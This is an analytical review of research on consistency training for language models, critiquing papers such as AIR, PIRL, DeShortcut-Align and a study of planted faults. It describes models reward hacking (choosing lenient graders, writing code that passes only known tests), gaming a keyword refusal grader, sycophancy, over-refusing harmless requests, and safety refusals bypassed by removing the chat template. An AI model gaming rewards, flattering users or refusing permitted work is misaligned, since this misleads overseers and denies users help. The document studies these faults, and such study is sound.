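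Wang and colleagues also measured how differently the model internally represents variants of the same task. They took the model's hidden state at the last token of each prompt and calculated its average distance from the centre of the task's group. This distance was 86.47 after GRPO and 71.54 after GRPO with AIR, a 17% drop that they interpret as a sign that the model has learned the variants' shared intent. But the distance would also fall by 17% if all the model's activations shrank by that much, and the paper does not compare it with the distance between different tasks. In the Google DeepMind experiments, BCT made a model's responses more alike while its activations moved further apart, so more similar responses do not necessarily mean more similar activations.

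### A keyword rule as the grader

Wang and colleagues tested AIR against a plainly broken grader. They replaced the judge for open safety variants with a rule that gave full marks to any response containing a stock refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry", but kept strict grading for the anchors. They then trained one policy with GRPO alone and another with GRPO and AIR, and had a separate judge assess how safe the free-text responses were.

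Both policies learned to earn nearly the full reward from the keyword rule, but the separate judge rated the GRPO policy's responses as poor and the AIR policy's as much safer. Wang and colleagues say AIR prevents the shortcut of empty compliance by keeping free text consistent with the anchors.

The AIR term cannot favor real refusals in the way described. Suppose one response apologizes and then provides the finished website, while another apologizes and actually refuses. The keyword rule gives both the same reward, *r*, and they share the same Δ because they answer the same prompt. The product λΔ*r* is therefore the same for both. The penalty compares average rewards, which are also equal once both policies have reached the maximum.

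AIR pushes against the keyword reward only when that reward exceeds the anchors' average. If the rule's maximum reward equals the reward for a correct anchor, this can happen only while the policy still gets some anchors wrong. Once it answers them all correctly, Δ can no longer be negative, and any remaining gap pushes the policy towards the keyword.

The experiment leaves several possible explanations for the difference in safety. Both policies also learned from strictly graded anchors, and some of that learning may carry over to free text. If AIR slowed the pursuit of the keyword early on, when the policy was still weak on the anchors, the carry-over would have had more time to take effect before the policy began apologising habitually. The order could matter because how often a policy already produces each rewarded behaviour partly determines which one it picks up first, as Lyu and colleagues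 found with judges' loopholes. The difference could also be chance, since the paper mentions only one run of each kind. Repeating the runs, and comparing the two policies at points where their keyword reward was equal, would help to separate these explanations.

### Whether the anchor deserves its role

The next checks do not appear in the paper. They rest on its formulas, settings and published percentages.

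AIR reduces the incentive for free-text reward above the anchor's, whether the policy earned that reward or hacked it. In the right-hand column of the earlier table, the developers want the constructive refusal, but AIR discourages it because the policy is bad at multiple choice. Wang and colleagues describe the open reward as true quality plus a spurious part that the policy can inflate. A negative Δ reduces the incentive for both parts. When the free-text reward is below the anchor's, AIR strengthens the incentive for both, so a trick that fools the judge is reinforced more strongly until the average free-text reward catches up with the anchors.

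This matters because models do not always behave better on the checkable version. *Fake Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, compiles published safety results in which models averaged 94.94% on open-ended tests and 78.3% on multiple-choice ones. A policy that started with a similar gap could earn higher rewards on free-text prompts than on their anchors, and AIR would initially hold the free-text rewards down. Ordinary training on the anchors should raise the reference over time, so the damage might be brief.

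A safety anchor also needs at least one acceptable option. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned harmful requests into multiple-choice questions with only harmful options, and some models that refused the open question endorsed one of the options. Adding an option to refuse removed most of the problem for several capable models. For moral anchors, a model that answers one kind of question well may not answer another kind well. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the values that ten models reported in a questionnaire only weakly matched the values behind their choices in concrete scenarios.

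AIR also assumes that the two reward scales are comparable. The safety judge gives a curt refusal 1.25 points. If a correct answer to an anchor scores 2.50, a policy that curtly declines every request in every format still has a gap of 1.25, and AIR pushes it towards friendlier refusals, which happens to be what the developers want. But if a correct answer to a safety anchor scored only 1.25, the same formula would push constructive refusals down towards curt ones. GRPO mostly normalises away the choice of points within a prompt, but in AIR that choice sets the target.

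### How strong the penalty is

With λ at 0.0008, the AIR term for the constructive refusal in the example is less than half a percent of its GRPO advantage. It is hard to see how a term this small could more than quadruple group accuracy on out-of-distribution safety tasks.

Part of the answer may be an implementation detail. The algorithm printed in the paper applies both the GRPO term and the AIR term to the probability of the whole response. In practice, GRPO is often computed token by token and divided by the response's length, as in the formula that *LEEPS* (2026) uses. The logarithm of a whole response's probability is a sum over its tokens, without that division. If the team's code averages the GRPO term and sums the AIR term, the AIR term for that refusal becomes as strong as its advantage at about 230 tokens, and stronger at greater lengths. Responses with written reasoning often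 run to several hundred tokens. The paper does not specify which version the team used, so anyone repeating the experiment with the same λ could apply a penalty hundreds of times weaker or stronger than the original.

AIR's term also acts when all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, unless the group's average matches the anchors'. *ExTra* (2026) proves that GRPO learns nothing from equal rewards. These are common with three responses per prompt, since a policy that is right 94% of the time will get all three right in about 83% of groups.

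However, it does not always push in a helpful direction. With the anchors at 3.75, three curt refusals each get a push of +0.0025, while three finished websites in the right layout each get only +0.0007. These pushes add up to a preference for better responses only across many groups.

Other methods get a learning signal from such groups without an anchor. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several, including one that builds advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token. Some of AIR's benefit might therefore come from the extra signal and not from the comparison with anchors. In mathematics, AIR raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 20 points under GRPO, even though a program grades every variant and there is no noisy judge to correct. This supports the extra-signal explanation, but only weakly, given the four-task decline under GSPO.

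A simple control would replace the anchors' average with a fixed number, such as the maximum reward. When a policy already answers every anchor correctly, the average equals the maximum, and AIR is just an extra incentive to increase free-text reward, which weakens as that reward approaches the maximum. If the fixed number worked as well as the average throughout training, the anchors would be contributing little beyond the ordinary GRPO training on them.

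### The comparison with V-REx

The paper gives AIR's weight and shows how results change with it. Performance was best with weights between 0.0008 and 0.001, and larger weights reduced accuracy. This comparison uses the same two kinds of evaluation as the main results. If the team chose the weight from this comparison, AIR's scores may be slightly inflated.

The paper reports neither a weight for V-REx nor a search for one. The theorem about worsening anchors applies only above a threshold weight. Total rewards in these runs range from −2.00 to 3.75, so an anchor and an open variant can differ by at most 5.75, and the threshold is at least 1/5.75, or about 0.17, though GRPO's rescaling of rewards shifts this figure somewhat. If the team gave V-REx the same weight as AIR, 0.0008, it was more than two hundred times too small to cause the failure in the theorem, unless summing log-probabilities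 multiplied it. If they used a much larger weight, a smaller one might have worked better. Either way, V-REx's poor results do not show that it fails when properly tuned.

The results also do not show that V-REx failed by damaging the anchors, because the accuracy figures combine anchors and open variants and the paper has no separate scores for anchors. If V-REx had mainly harmed free text, the totals could look the same. The milder losses in mathematics fit the paper's explanation, since a smaller difference in reliability leaves a smaller gap to close, but they also fit any explanation in which the judge caused the problem.

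The six V-REx group accuracies on the first test set are also puzzling, because none corresponds to a whole number of tasks. The other methods' percentages imply that this set has 104 safety tasks, so 36 successes would be 34.62% and 37 would be 35.58%, but the table has 35.40% for GRPO with V-REx. All the V-REx figures on the out-of-distribution set do correspond to whole numbers of tasks. The team may have averaged several checkpoints or used a slightly different set of tasks, but the paper does not mention either.

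Of the 102 out-of-distribution safety tasks, GRPO succeeded on 14, V-REx on 9 and AIR on 62. Chance in the choice of tasks could easily explain the gap between 14 and 9, but not the one between 14 and 62. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the paper gives no error bars or number of random seeds, and each row of the table may be a single run. AIR helped on safety and moral tasks under two different optimisers, which makes it somewhat less likely that its gains are a fluke of one run.

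The safety tests also reward refusal, and the safety tasks all start from harmful requests, so a model that had become too quick to refuse would score well. The mathematics results rule out a model that refuses everything, but the paper doesn't test whether the model refuses harmless requests that merely look dangerous, the fault that BCT caused in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Training on the checkable version directly

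Developers could also skip the penalty and train on checkable versions of open-ended tasks. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turned about 20,000 preference pairs into two-option questions, with the options in random order. The model reasons about which response is better and answers with a letter, and a program checks the answer against the recorded preference. At test time the model writes its own responses as usual.

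Across seven tests of open-ended writing and instruction following, this training beat ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model by an average of 3.29 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 2.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Judging answers can thus improve how well a model writes them, which makes it more plausible that anchors help free text even without a penalty. A stronger reward model might have narrowed the gap, because the one used, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, picked the better answer only 53% of the time on the part of RM-Bench where style is misleading.

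With multiple-choice training alone, responses stayed far shorter than with ordinary training, presumably because the task requires only a letter. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added ordinary training with the reward model on a small set of prompts, at a tenth of the weight. The method therefore still relies in part on the open-ended grader it was meant to replace.

An answer that a program can check may also be wrong. The right letter in these converted pairs stands for whichever response is marked as preferred in the dataset, while in a GSM8K anchor it stands for an answer that anyone can verify. If the people or models who labelled the data overrated long answers, the program will reward the model for choosing the longer one, and an anchor built this way would pass the same bias to every free-text variant tied to it.

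## Tests with paraphrases and changed templates

Developers can train a model on several wordings of each task without penalising differences between its responses. If the grader scores the responses to every wording correctly, the policy with the highest average reward responds well to all of them, so it is already consistent. A penalty could still speed up training or help the good behaviour carry over to new wordings, and it is more useful when responses to some wordings can't be graded reliably. To measure what a penalty adds, researchers need to train models with and without it on the same varied prompts, as in the AIR experiments. Studies of paraphrases, new answer formats and missing chat templates make this comparison only in part.

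### A majority vote as the training label

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) presents each classification question in 4 to 15 templates, which are fixed wordings with gaps for the details, and trains the model on the answer it gives most often. The method uses neither a grader nor correct answers.

1. Under each template, the model scores every possible answer and picks the one with the highest score.
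2. If more than half the templates lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the training label. Otherwise, training skips the question.
3. A first loss raises the probability of the label under every template.
4. A second loss pulls the model's predictions under the other templates towards those under the templates where it chose the label most confidently.

With *V* templates and label *c*, the first loss is

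$$L_{\text{vote}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log \pi(c \mid x_v)$$

If *T* is the set of confident templates and *S* is the rest, the main part of the second loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{KL}\big(q_s \,\|\, \bar q_T\big)$$

*q*ₛ is the model's token probabilities for the answer under template *s*, and *q̄*_T is their average over the confident templates. The weight *w* grows as the label becomes less probable in *S* relative to *T*.

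The team tested the method on eleven datasets. The tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the ending of a story, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. F1 measures quality as a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses cases of a label or applies the label wrongly. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. The table gives average changes in points for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Swarm distillation is an older method that makes the predictions for pairs of templates more similar without choosing a label.

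| Training | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | +1.40 | −0.38 |
| Vote only | +8.36 | +11.68 |
| Vote and second loss | +8.94 | +11.62 |

Almost all the improvement comes from training on the vote, which is ordinary fine-tuning on varied prompts except that the model supplies the label. The second loss, the actual consistency penalty, adds about half a point of F1 and does not improve agreement. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the full method raised F1 by 7.98 points and agreement by 14.21, but the team did not test the vote alone on that model.

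Some of the benefit carried over to new templates. On three datasets with 15 templates each, the team trained models on the first 5 or 10 templates and tested them on the last 5. F1 and agreement mostly rose with the number of training templates, although there was a slight dip on one dataset at 10. The paper also reports results for 15 training templates, but those models must have trained on the test templates too.

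The benefit also carried over to other datasets. Across 80 pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset, F1 rose in 74 and agreement rose in 64. Training on COPA, a small set of cause-and-effect questions, raised F1 on the other ten datasets by an average of 11.8 points. Memorised COPA labels cannot explain gains on other datasets, so the model probably learned something general about answering such prompts.

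Hejabi and colleagues also checked whether all the model's internal states had simply become more alike, a check that the AIR paper lacks. The states had not done so on one of the sentence-pair datasets, where those for examples with the same correct answer moved closer together, but the average states for different answers moved slightly further apart.

The study did not use a grader, so it does not show what happens when the grader is noisy. It also does not show that the models' sensitivity to templates was a shortcut. The released models already had this sensitivity, and nothing indicates that earlier training had rewarded the failures.

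### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model answers five wordings of a question whose right answer is "yes". If consistency training works perfectly, the model will give the majority answer to every wording.

| Answers before training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes, 2 no | 60% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 2 yes, 3 no | 40% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

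If seven questions in ten are of the first kind, overall accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. If only three in ten are, it falls from 46% to 30%. Agreement rises from 40% to 100% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from agreement alone whether accuracy rose or fell.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale on the word-sense dataset, where Llama's agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Qwen's agreement rose on all three datasets with the least reliable majority labels, but its F1 stayed flat on one and fell slightly on the other two.

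Majority voting can also spread a shortcut that affects most variants of a question. If four of five variants include the user's wrong guess, a sycophantic model will give that wrong answer at least four times, and it will become the label for the fifth variant too. Choosing the most confident templates does not help, because the method chooses only among those that gave the majority answer.

### Adversarial changes to the instruction

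Reinforcement learning can make a model depend on a template. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, trained models to answer questions about images such as exam diagrams, medical scans and documents. In ordinary training, a fixed rule gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer in the required format and 0 to everything else, including correct answers in the wrong format.

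Training on one format also doesn't determine how the model behaves on other formats. Suppose one policy always uses the training format and another uses whichever format the prompt requests. Both earn full reward in training. If 20% of later prompts request a new format, the first policy can fail on all of them while the second succeeds, so their overall success rates can differ by 20 percentage points.

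The full method, Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), changes three things:

- It draws each training prompt from five templates.
- It gives +1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format and −1 if the format is missing, plus a very small bonus for meaning.
- It perturbs the instruction adversarially and trains the model to respond as it would to the clean prompt.

The adversary does not write a new instruction. It adds a small vector to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the instruction's tokens, and adjusts that vector in the direction that lowers the model's expected reward. The size of the vector is limited, and the image and question stay the same. The penalty then compares the model's next-token probabilities on the perturbed and clean prompts:

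$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(p_t^{\text{perturbed}} \,\|\, \text{sg}(p_t^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the response, and sg is again the stop-gradient, applied to the predictions for the clean prompt.

The next table averages the published accuracies over seven benchmarks. The first figure in each cell is for the training template, and the second is for a pool of up to 15 templates with the same meaning.

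| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% / 49.9% | 55.4% / 55.8% |
| GRPO, one template | 52.2% / 49.2% | 57.5% / 56.3% |
| GRPO, five templates | 51.5% / 50.4% | 57.0% / 56.1% |
| Full method | 52.8% / 52.7% | 58.4% / 57.8% |

Plain GRPO made Qwen2.5-VL more accurate on the training template but slightly less accurate than the untrained model on changed ones. Training on five templates removed more than half of the drop in accuracy on changed templates. The full method removed nearly all of it and gave both models their highest accuracy on changed templates. On Qwen3-VL, however, training on five templates did not beat training on one.

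The full method also uses a different reward, so this table does not isolate the effect of the penalty. An ablation on three exam benchmarks with Qwen2.5-VL comes closer to isolating it. On changed templates, accuracy was 41.9% with plain GRPO and 43.6% with five templates. It rose to 44.4% when the new reward was added, and to 45.1% when the adversary and penalty were added too. The last gain is only 0.7 points, and the last two figures each have a standard deviation of 0.5 across three seeds. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation does not show that the new reward or the adversary is needed in addition to varied templates.

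The two models' results on the medical benchmarks may not be independent. For both the five-template baseline and the full method, the change in accuracy under new templates is the same in the two models, to the nearest tenth of a point, on all three benchmarks. Six such matches are unlikely to arise by chance.

A harder test altered the questions and images as well. On a set of radiology questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL trained with plain GRPO fell from 73.5% on the original questions to 61.4% on the altered ones, below the untrained model's 66.1%. The full method reached 65.3%, so it did not keep the gain from training either. On MathVista, when the test converted multiple-choice questions to free-form ones, every version of both models, trained or not, lost 47 to 49 points. Training on reworded instructions did not narrow this gap between answer formats, although free-form questions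 are also harder to answer by guessing.

The grader in this study was a fixed rule, not a noisy judge. Accuracy dropped on new templates only after training with rewards, so the fault fits the definition of a prompt-specific shortcut fairly well. The models may have learned to always use the training format, which would earn reward on one template and fail on another. But the accuracy figures do not separate wrong answers from correct answers in the wrong format, so they cannot confirm this explanation. Accuracy on changed templates did improve, which measuring agreement alone could not have shown.

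### Refusals that depend on the chat template

A chat template surrounds a conversation with markers that open the user's and the assistant's turns, and sometimes adds a general instruction. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training can tie refusals to the template. In one example, a user asked for 20 fake positive reviews of an iPhone repair shop and 20 fake negative reviews of its rival. A published safety-trained model refused when the template was present but helped plan the reviews when it was missing. Anyone running an open model can remove the template, although ordinary users of a chat service never do.

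The team compared how often models resisted harmful requests with and without the template. For the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average gap was 1.2 points before safety training and 6.5 points after GRPO. For the 14-billion-parameter version, it went from −1.3 to 11.7. Training with rewards therefore created the dependence on the template in these two models, as the definition of a shortcut requires. But Qwen3-4B's gap was already 13.8 points before safety training and hardly changed with GRPO.

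The models also refused harmless requests that contained alarming words. On 150 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones that used the same sensitive words, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. To correct this, DeShortcut-Align masks each word of a harmful request to find which words affect the refusal most. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing those words to add to the training data.

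The consistency loss deals with the template. During reinforcement learning, the model responds to a prompt with its template, and a GPT-4o judge scores the response. If the score exceeds 0.8, training also raises the probability of that response when the model cannot attend to the template's tokens:

$$L_{\text{cf}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x_{\text{hidden}})$$

Here *x*_hidden is the same prompt with the template hidden. This resembles BCT in reverse, because the good response comes from the prompt with the template. The judge's threshold keeps low-scoring responses from becoming targets, but the model will still learn to copy any bad response that the judge scores above the threshold.

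The table shows what each part contributed for the 7-billion-parameter model. The two middle columns give averages over three collections of harmful requests, and the last column gives the average over three collections of harmless ones.

| Training | Resisted harmful requests, with template | Resisted harmful requests, without template | Failed to help fully with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
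| GRPO | 99.9% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| With harmless requests added | 98.4% | 85.5% | 28.7% |
| With consistency loss only | 99.3% | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| With both | 97.1% | 93.4% | 31.0% |

The consistency loss made the model safer without the template, whether or not the training data included the extra harmless requests. However, a model trained with this loss alone still refused most harmless requests. The model over-refuses with the template, so training it to behave the same way without the template does not correct the problem.

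The full method had a smaller gap than plain GRPO, 3.6 points instead of 6.5, because resistance with the template fell. Resistance without the template stayed at 93.4%. The full method's advantage over plain GRPO is that it made the model much more helpful on harmless requests without making it less safe when the template was missing.

The gap narrowed as the weight on the consistency loss increased. At a weight of 0.01, the gap was 7.5 points, slightly worse than with plain GRPO, so the loss was too weak to offset the extra dependence on the template that came with the harmless requests. At 0.1, the weight the team chose, the gap was 3.6 points and the model solved 92.4% of problems on a mathematics test. At 0.5, the gap was 1.7 points, but the mathematics score fell to 88.6%.

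Liu and colleagues also used the consistency loss in supervised fine-tuning, where it trains the model on the same example response with the template hidden. This amounts to ordinary training on a second version of the prompt. Adding this loss to standard fine-tuning reduced the gap from 12.8 to 4.8 points, so training on varied prompts with a good target can close much of the gap without a separate measure of disagreement. The reinforcement-learning experiments lack the matching control, a model trained with GRPO on prompts both with and without the template.

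The tests removed the same template that training had hidden, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar templates. The full method raised average resistance to three automated jailbreak methods from 92.7% to 97.7%, but the team did not test how much the consistency loss contributed. GPT-4o probably made some grading errors during training, and the team did not vary those errors or measure their effect.

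### Equal information and equal answers

A consistency reward is useful only if it measures something that should stay the same. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give equally informative advice to men and women. They used questions about jobs and investments, each in a male and a female version. The reward combined a score for the amount of information in a response with a score for how similar that amount was across the two versions.

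The amount of information was the Shannon entropy of the response text:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of the text made up of symbol *v*. Entropy is high when a text uses many different symbols about equally often, and it does not depend on their order or meaning. "Buy bonds, not stocks" and "Buy stocks, not bonds" contain the same words and letters, so they have the same entropy even though they give opposite advice. A model could give every man the first answer and every woman the second and still get the full consistency score.

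The score can also penalise answers that agree. If one response recommends bonds in one sentence and the other makes the same recommendation with several examples, their entropies will usually differ. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may miss some of what users value in consistency.

The average entropy for job questions was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. For investment questions, it was 4.35 for men and 4.56 for women before training, and 4.45 and 4.48 afterwards. But neither of the original differences was statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 and 0.16), so it is unclear whether there was an inconsistency to remove. Of the 51 individual questions, 3 had a difference significant at the 5% level before training and 2 did afterwards, but chance alone would produce two or three.

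The grader was a fixed formula. It had no random error, but it was only loosely connected to the quality the developers wanted. Nothing indicates that earlier rewards had taught the model to treat men and women differently, so the study does not test the removal of a prompt-specific shortcut. It also does not measure accuracy. Apart from one example about choosing a college, it does not report whether men and women received the same recommendations.

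## When consistency training strengthens the wrong behaviour

Most consistency methods take their training targets from the model itself. If the model already has a fault, the targets may contain it, and training can make it more common. To find out when this happens, Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, planted faults in language models and trained the models with seven consistency methods. Across the methods, training usually reduced two of the faults, had no overall effect on a third, and tended to increase sycophancy.

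### Four planted faults

The team made 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to show one known fault. They trained each of four faults into five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each combination of fault and model, and into two 70-billion-parameter models, using one seed.

- For reward hacking, the model learned from examples of gaming a scoring rule. The test had 24 tasks in which it could, for instance, choose a lenient grader or write code that worked only on the known test cases.
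- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after narrow training. The model learned to give subtly risky financial advice, and the test asked 56 open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.
- For sycophancy, the model learned from about 20 arithmetic problems in which a user gave the correct answer and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answers were wrong.
- For spurious correlation, the model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which the positive reviews mentioned ambiance and the negative ones did not. The test used 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern.

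Most of the experiments had three phases.

1. Fine-tuning planted the fault.
2. The model answered new prompts, typically 500 of them, and a consistency method turned its answers into training targets.
3. The model trained on those targets, and the team measured the fault again.

Five of the seven methods have a labelling phase. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest average log-probability per token. Diverse decoding generates three answers by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model prefers. Multi-view consistency requests an answer in three formats and keeps the plain one if it agrees with at least one of the others. In self-refinement the model revises its own draft, and in self-rewarding it trains on its answer and the score it gave that answer. The other two, ACT and BCT, skip the labelling phase and penalise the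 model for treating clean and wrapped prompts differently.

Africa and Mani subtracted the fault's rate after the first phase from its rate after the third, so a negative change is an improvement. These changes varied widely between runs. Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 28.6, and about a fifth of runs showed no reduction. Because a few extreme runs can dominate an average, Africa and Mani also measured the share of runs in which the fault became less common. If a method had no systematic effect, this share should be about half.

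The count treats a run with no change as a failure to improve, which matters for sycophancy because some models probably started close to 100% and had no room to rise. Runs that share a starting model are also not independent. The paper gives odds of about two in a million for ACT's reduction of reward hacking in all 20 runs, but if each of five models counted as one observation, the same result would have a *p*-value of 0.06.

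The paper's total of 602 runs is made up of 522 with the five labelling methods and 80 with ACT or BCT. However, its significance tests include 160 runs with ACT or BCT, for a total of 682.

### Results for ACT and BCT

The next table gives the average change in percentage points, followed by the share of runs in which the fault became less common. The starting rates are averages over all the model organisms.

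| Planted fault | Starting rate | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |

Both methods removed most of the reward hacking and nearly all the emergent misalignment. The team had induced the misalignment using prompts that included a remark, such as one about the user's willingness to take significant risks, and the wrapped prompts added that same remark. The clean prompts therefore probably gave a better reference, as they did when BCT removed the effect of a trigger phrase from inoculated models.

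However, the models may have lost most of their general ability. They averaged 25.7% on MMLU after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, when guessing would earn 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. Africa and Mani describe this as trading capability for safety, but a general breakdown could produce the first three rows of the table. A model that cannot answer questions also cannot carry out a clever hack, and the test for emergent misalignment discards incoherent answers. For sycophancy, a GPT-4o judge decided whether the model had agreed with the wrong answer or corrected it, and might have counted a muddled response as agreement because it corrected nothing.

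The severity of the breakdown is unclear because the capability figures conflict. The per-model results put Mistral 7B at 24.9% on MMLU across 100 runs with the labelling methods, which is impossible if each of those methods averaged about 52% with a spread of one point. Examples of the models' ordinary answers after ACT and BCT would help show how serious it was. Without them, the large changes in the table are weak evidence about what these methods do to a working model.

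The judges are a further source of uncertainty. The team tested whether the results for emergent misalignment depended on the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of 75 runs at every threshold. But these runs do not seem to be representative, because the figure at the paper's usual threshold was 97%, compared with 64% in the main results for the labelling methods.

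### The fault closest to a learned shortcut

The restaurant-review fault most resembles the shortcuts that consistency training is supposed to remove, because an irrelevant feature predicts the right answer in training and then stops doing so. ACT increased reliance on that feature by 9.5 points, and BCT reduced it by 13.2. Reliance fell in 6 of 20 runs with ACT and 14 of 20 with BCT, and neither count differs significantly from chance. Comparing the two counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, before allowing for shared starting models, so BCT may do better than ACT here. Across all seven methods, reliance fell in 86 of 173 runs, or about half.

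We should expect no effect from the labelling methods, because they compare answers about the same review. Multi-view consistency compares a plain answer, an answer with written reasoning and an answer in a data format. If the review mentions ambiance, the mention is present in all three cases, so a model that relies on it can give the same wrong rating each time. The method then keeps that rating as a training target. Comparing several sampled answers to one review has the same limitation.

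A method could detect this shortcut by pairing each review with a copy in which an editor had removed the remark about ambiance, as long as the correct rating stayed the same. The neutral result is therefore weak evidence about consistency training on prompts that do vary the relevant feature.

The team planted all four faults with example responses rather than through a noisy grader, and no grader rewarded them during the third phase. In reinforcement learning, a flawed grader would keep rewarding the shortcut while the consistency penalty discouraged it, and these experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

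### Selecting the highest-scoring answer

Several of the labelling methods generate multiple answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani worked out when this should strengthen a fault. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* shows the fault:

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{fault} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

If η never falls as the score rises, choosing the best of *k* answers makes the fault at least as common in the training targets as in the model's ordinary answers, and increasing *k* never makes it less common. If η never rises with the score, the reverse is true. The fault's rate in the targets is the average of η over the chosen scores, and a larger *k* shifts those scores upwards because the best of *k* independent answers scores below a given level only if all *k* do.

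Suppose 40% of the answers in the lower-scoring half show the fault and 60% of those in the upper half do. The ordinary rate is 50%. With three answers per prompt, the best one comes from the upper half seven times out of eight, so the rate in the targets is

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 60\% + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 40\% = 57.5\%$$

With 16 answers, it is almost 60%. It can't go higher, because the selected answer can only be of a kind the model already gives.

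In most of the measured cases, the fault's rate barely varied with the answers' scores. In the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, the rate of reward hacking stayed between 47% and 56% across ten groups of answers ranked by score. Selecting answers by score could therefore change the rate in the training targets by only about five points. Yet reward hacking in the two 70-billion-parameter models rose by an average of 23 points after training.

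The proposition describes the targets, not the trained model, so training could in principle magnify a small difference between them. But the team also varied *k*, the number of answers per prompt, using Llama-3.1-8B with planted reward hacking, and found that the improvement did not need selection. With one answer per prompt, and so no selection, reward hacking fell by 17.1 with self-confidence, 14.6 with diverse decoding and 22.0 with self-rewarding. With 16 answers, it fell by only 9.8, 9.8 and 7.3, respectively.

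The units of these figures are uncertain. The paper gives a starting rate of 22.8% for both this experiment and a related one in which reward hacking fell by 39.0, so that fall can't be in percentage points. In the related experiment, the team replaced half the targets with answers from another Llama model. The reduction grew from 19.5 to 39.0 with answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, but shrank from 24.9 to 2.4 with answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model. The two conditions were the same before any replacement, so the difference between 19.5 and 24.9 gives an idea of the noise.

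Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably a shift in the whole distribution of answers. They define its size as the KL divergence of the targets from the model's ordinary answers to the same prompts. Choosing among candidate answers can cause such a shift, but so can sampling more conservatively, adding an instruction to the prompt or cutting answers off at 256 tokens. Without such a shift, training on a large sample of the model's own answers would not change the model on average, because each answer would appear in the targets as often as the model already gives it.

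### A control without selection

As a control, the team had four of the models answer each prompt once, always taking the most probable next token, and trained them on those answers without scoring or filtering. The table compares the control's average changes, in percentage points, with those of the five labelling methods on the smaller models.

| Training | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
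|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |

Three of the consistency methods reduced reward hacking less than the control did, so training on a model's own answers can account for much of that improvement. Diverse decoding is the clear exception, as it reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the control on matching models and seeds.

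Four of the five methods raised average sycophancy, but the control did not. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that scoring and selection contribute to sycophancy, even though their flat curves count against selection as the main cause of the other changes. The evidence is thin. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control runs, which is within the five methods' range of 12% to 42%, so the control looks much like them by this measure. In the paired comparisons, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control, by 7.2 points (*p* = 0.042, before correction for multiple comparisons). The control also differed from most of the methods in generating answers without randomness.

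Another test used an external reward model to choose among the sampled answers, a common practice in training released models. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average increase was just 1.5 points. The paper counts the other 18 runs as increases, though some may not have changed.

### One base model behind most of the sycophancy

The team compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version, which had already had preference training. With the five labelling methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base model and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned one. Reward hacking fell by similar amounts in both (16.0 and 14.9 points). Africa and Mani conclude that preference training protects a model against this increase in sycophancy, and they recommend addressing sycophancy before any consistency training.

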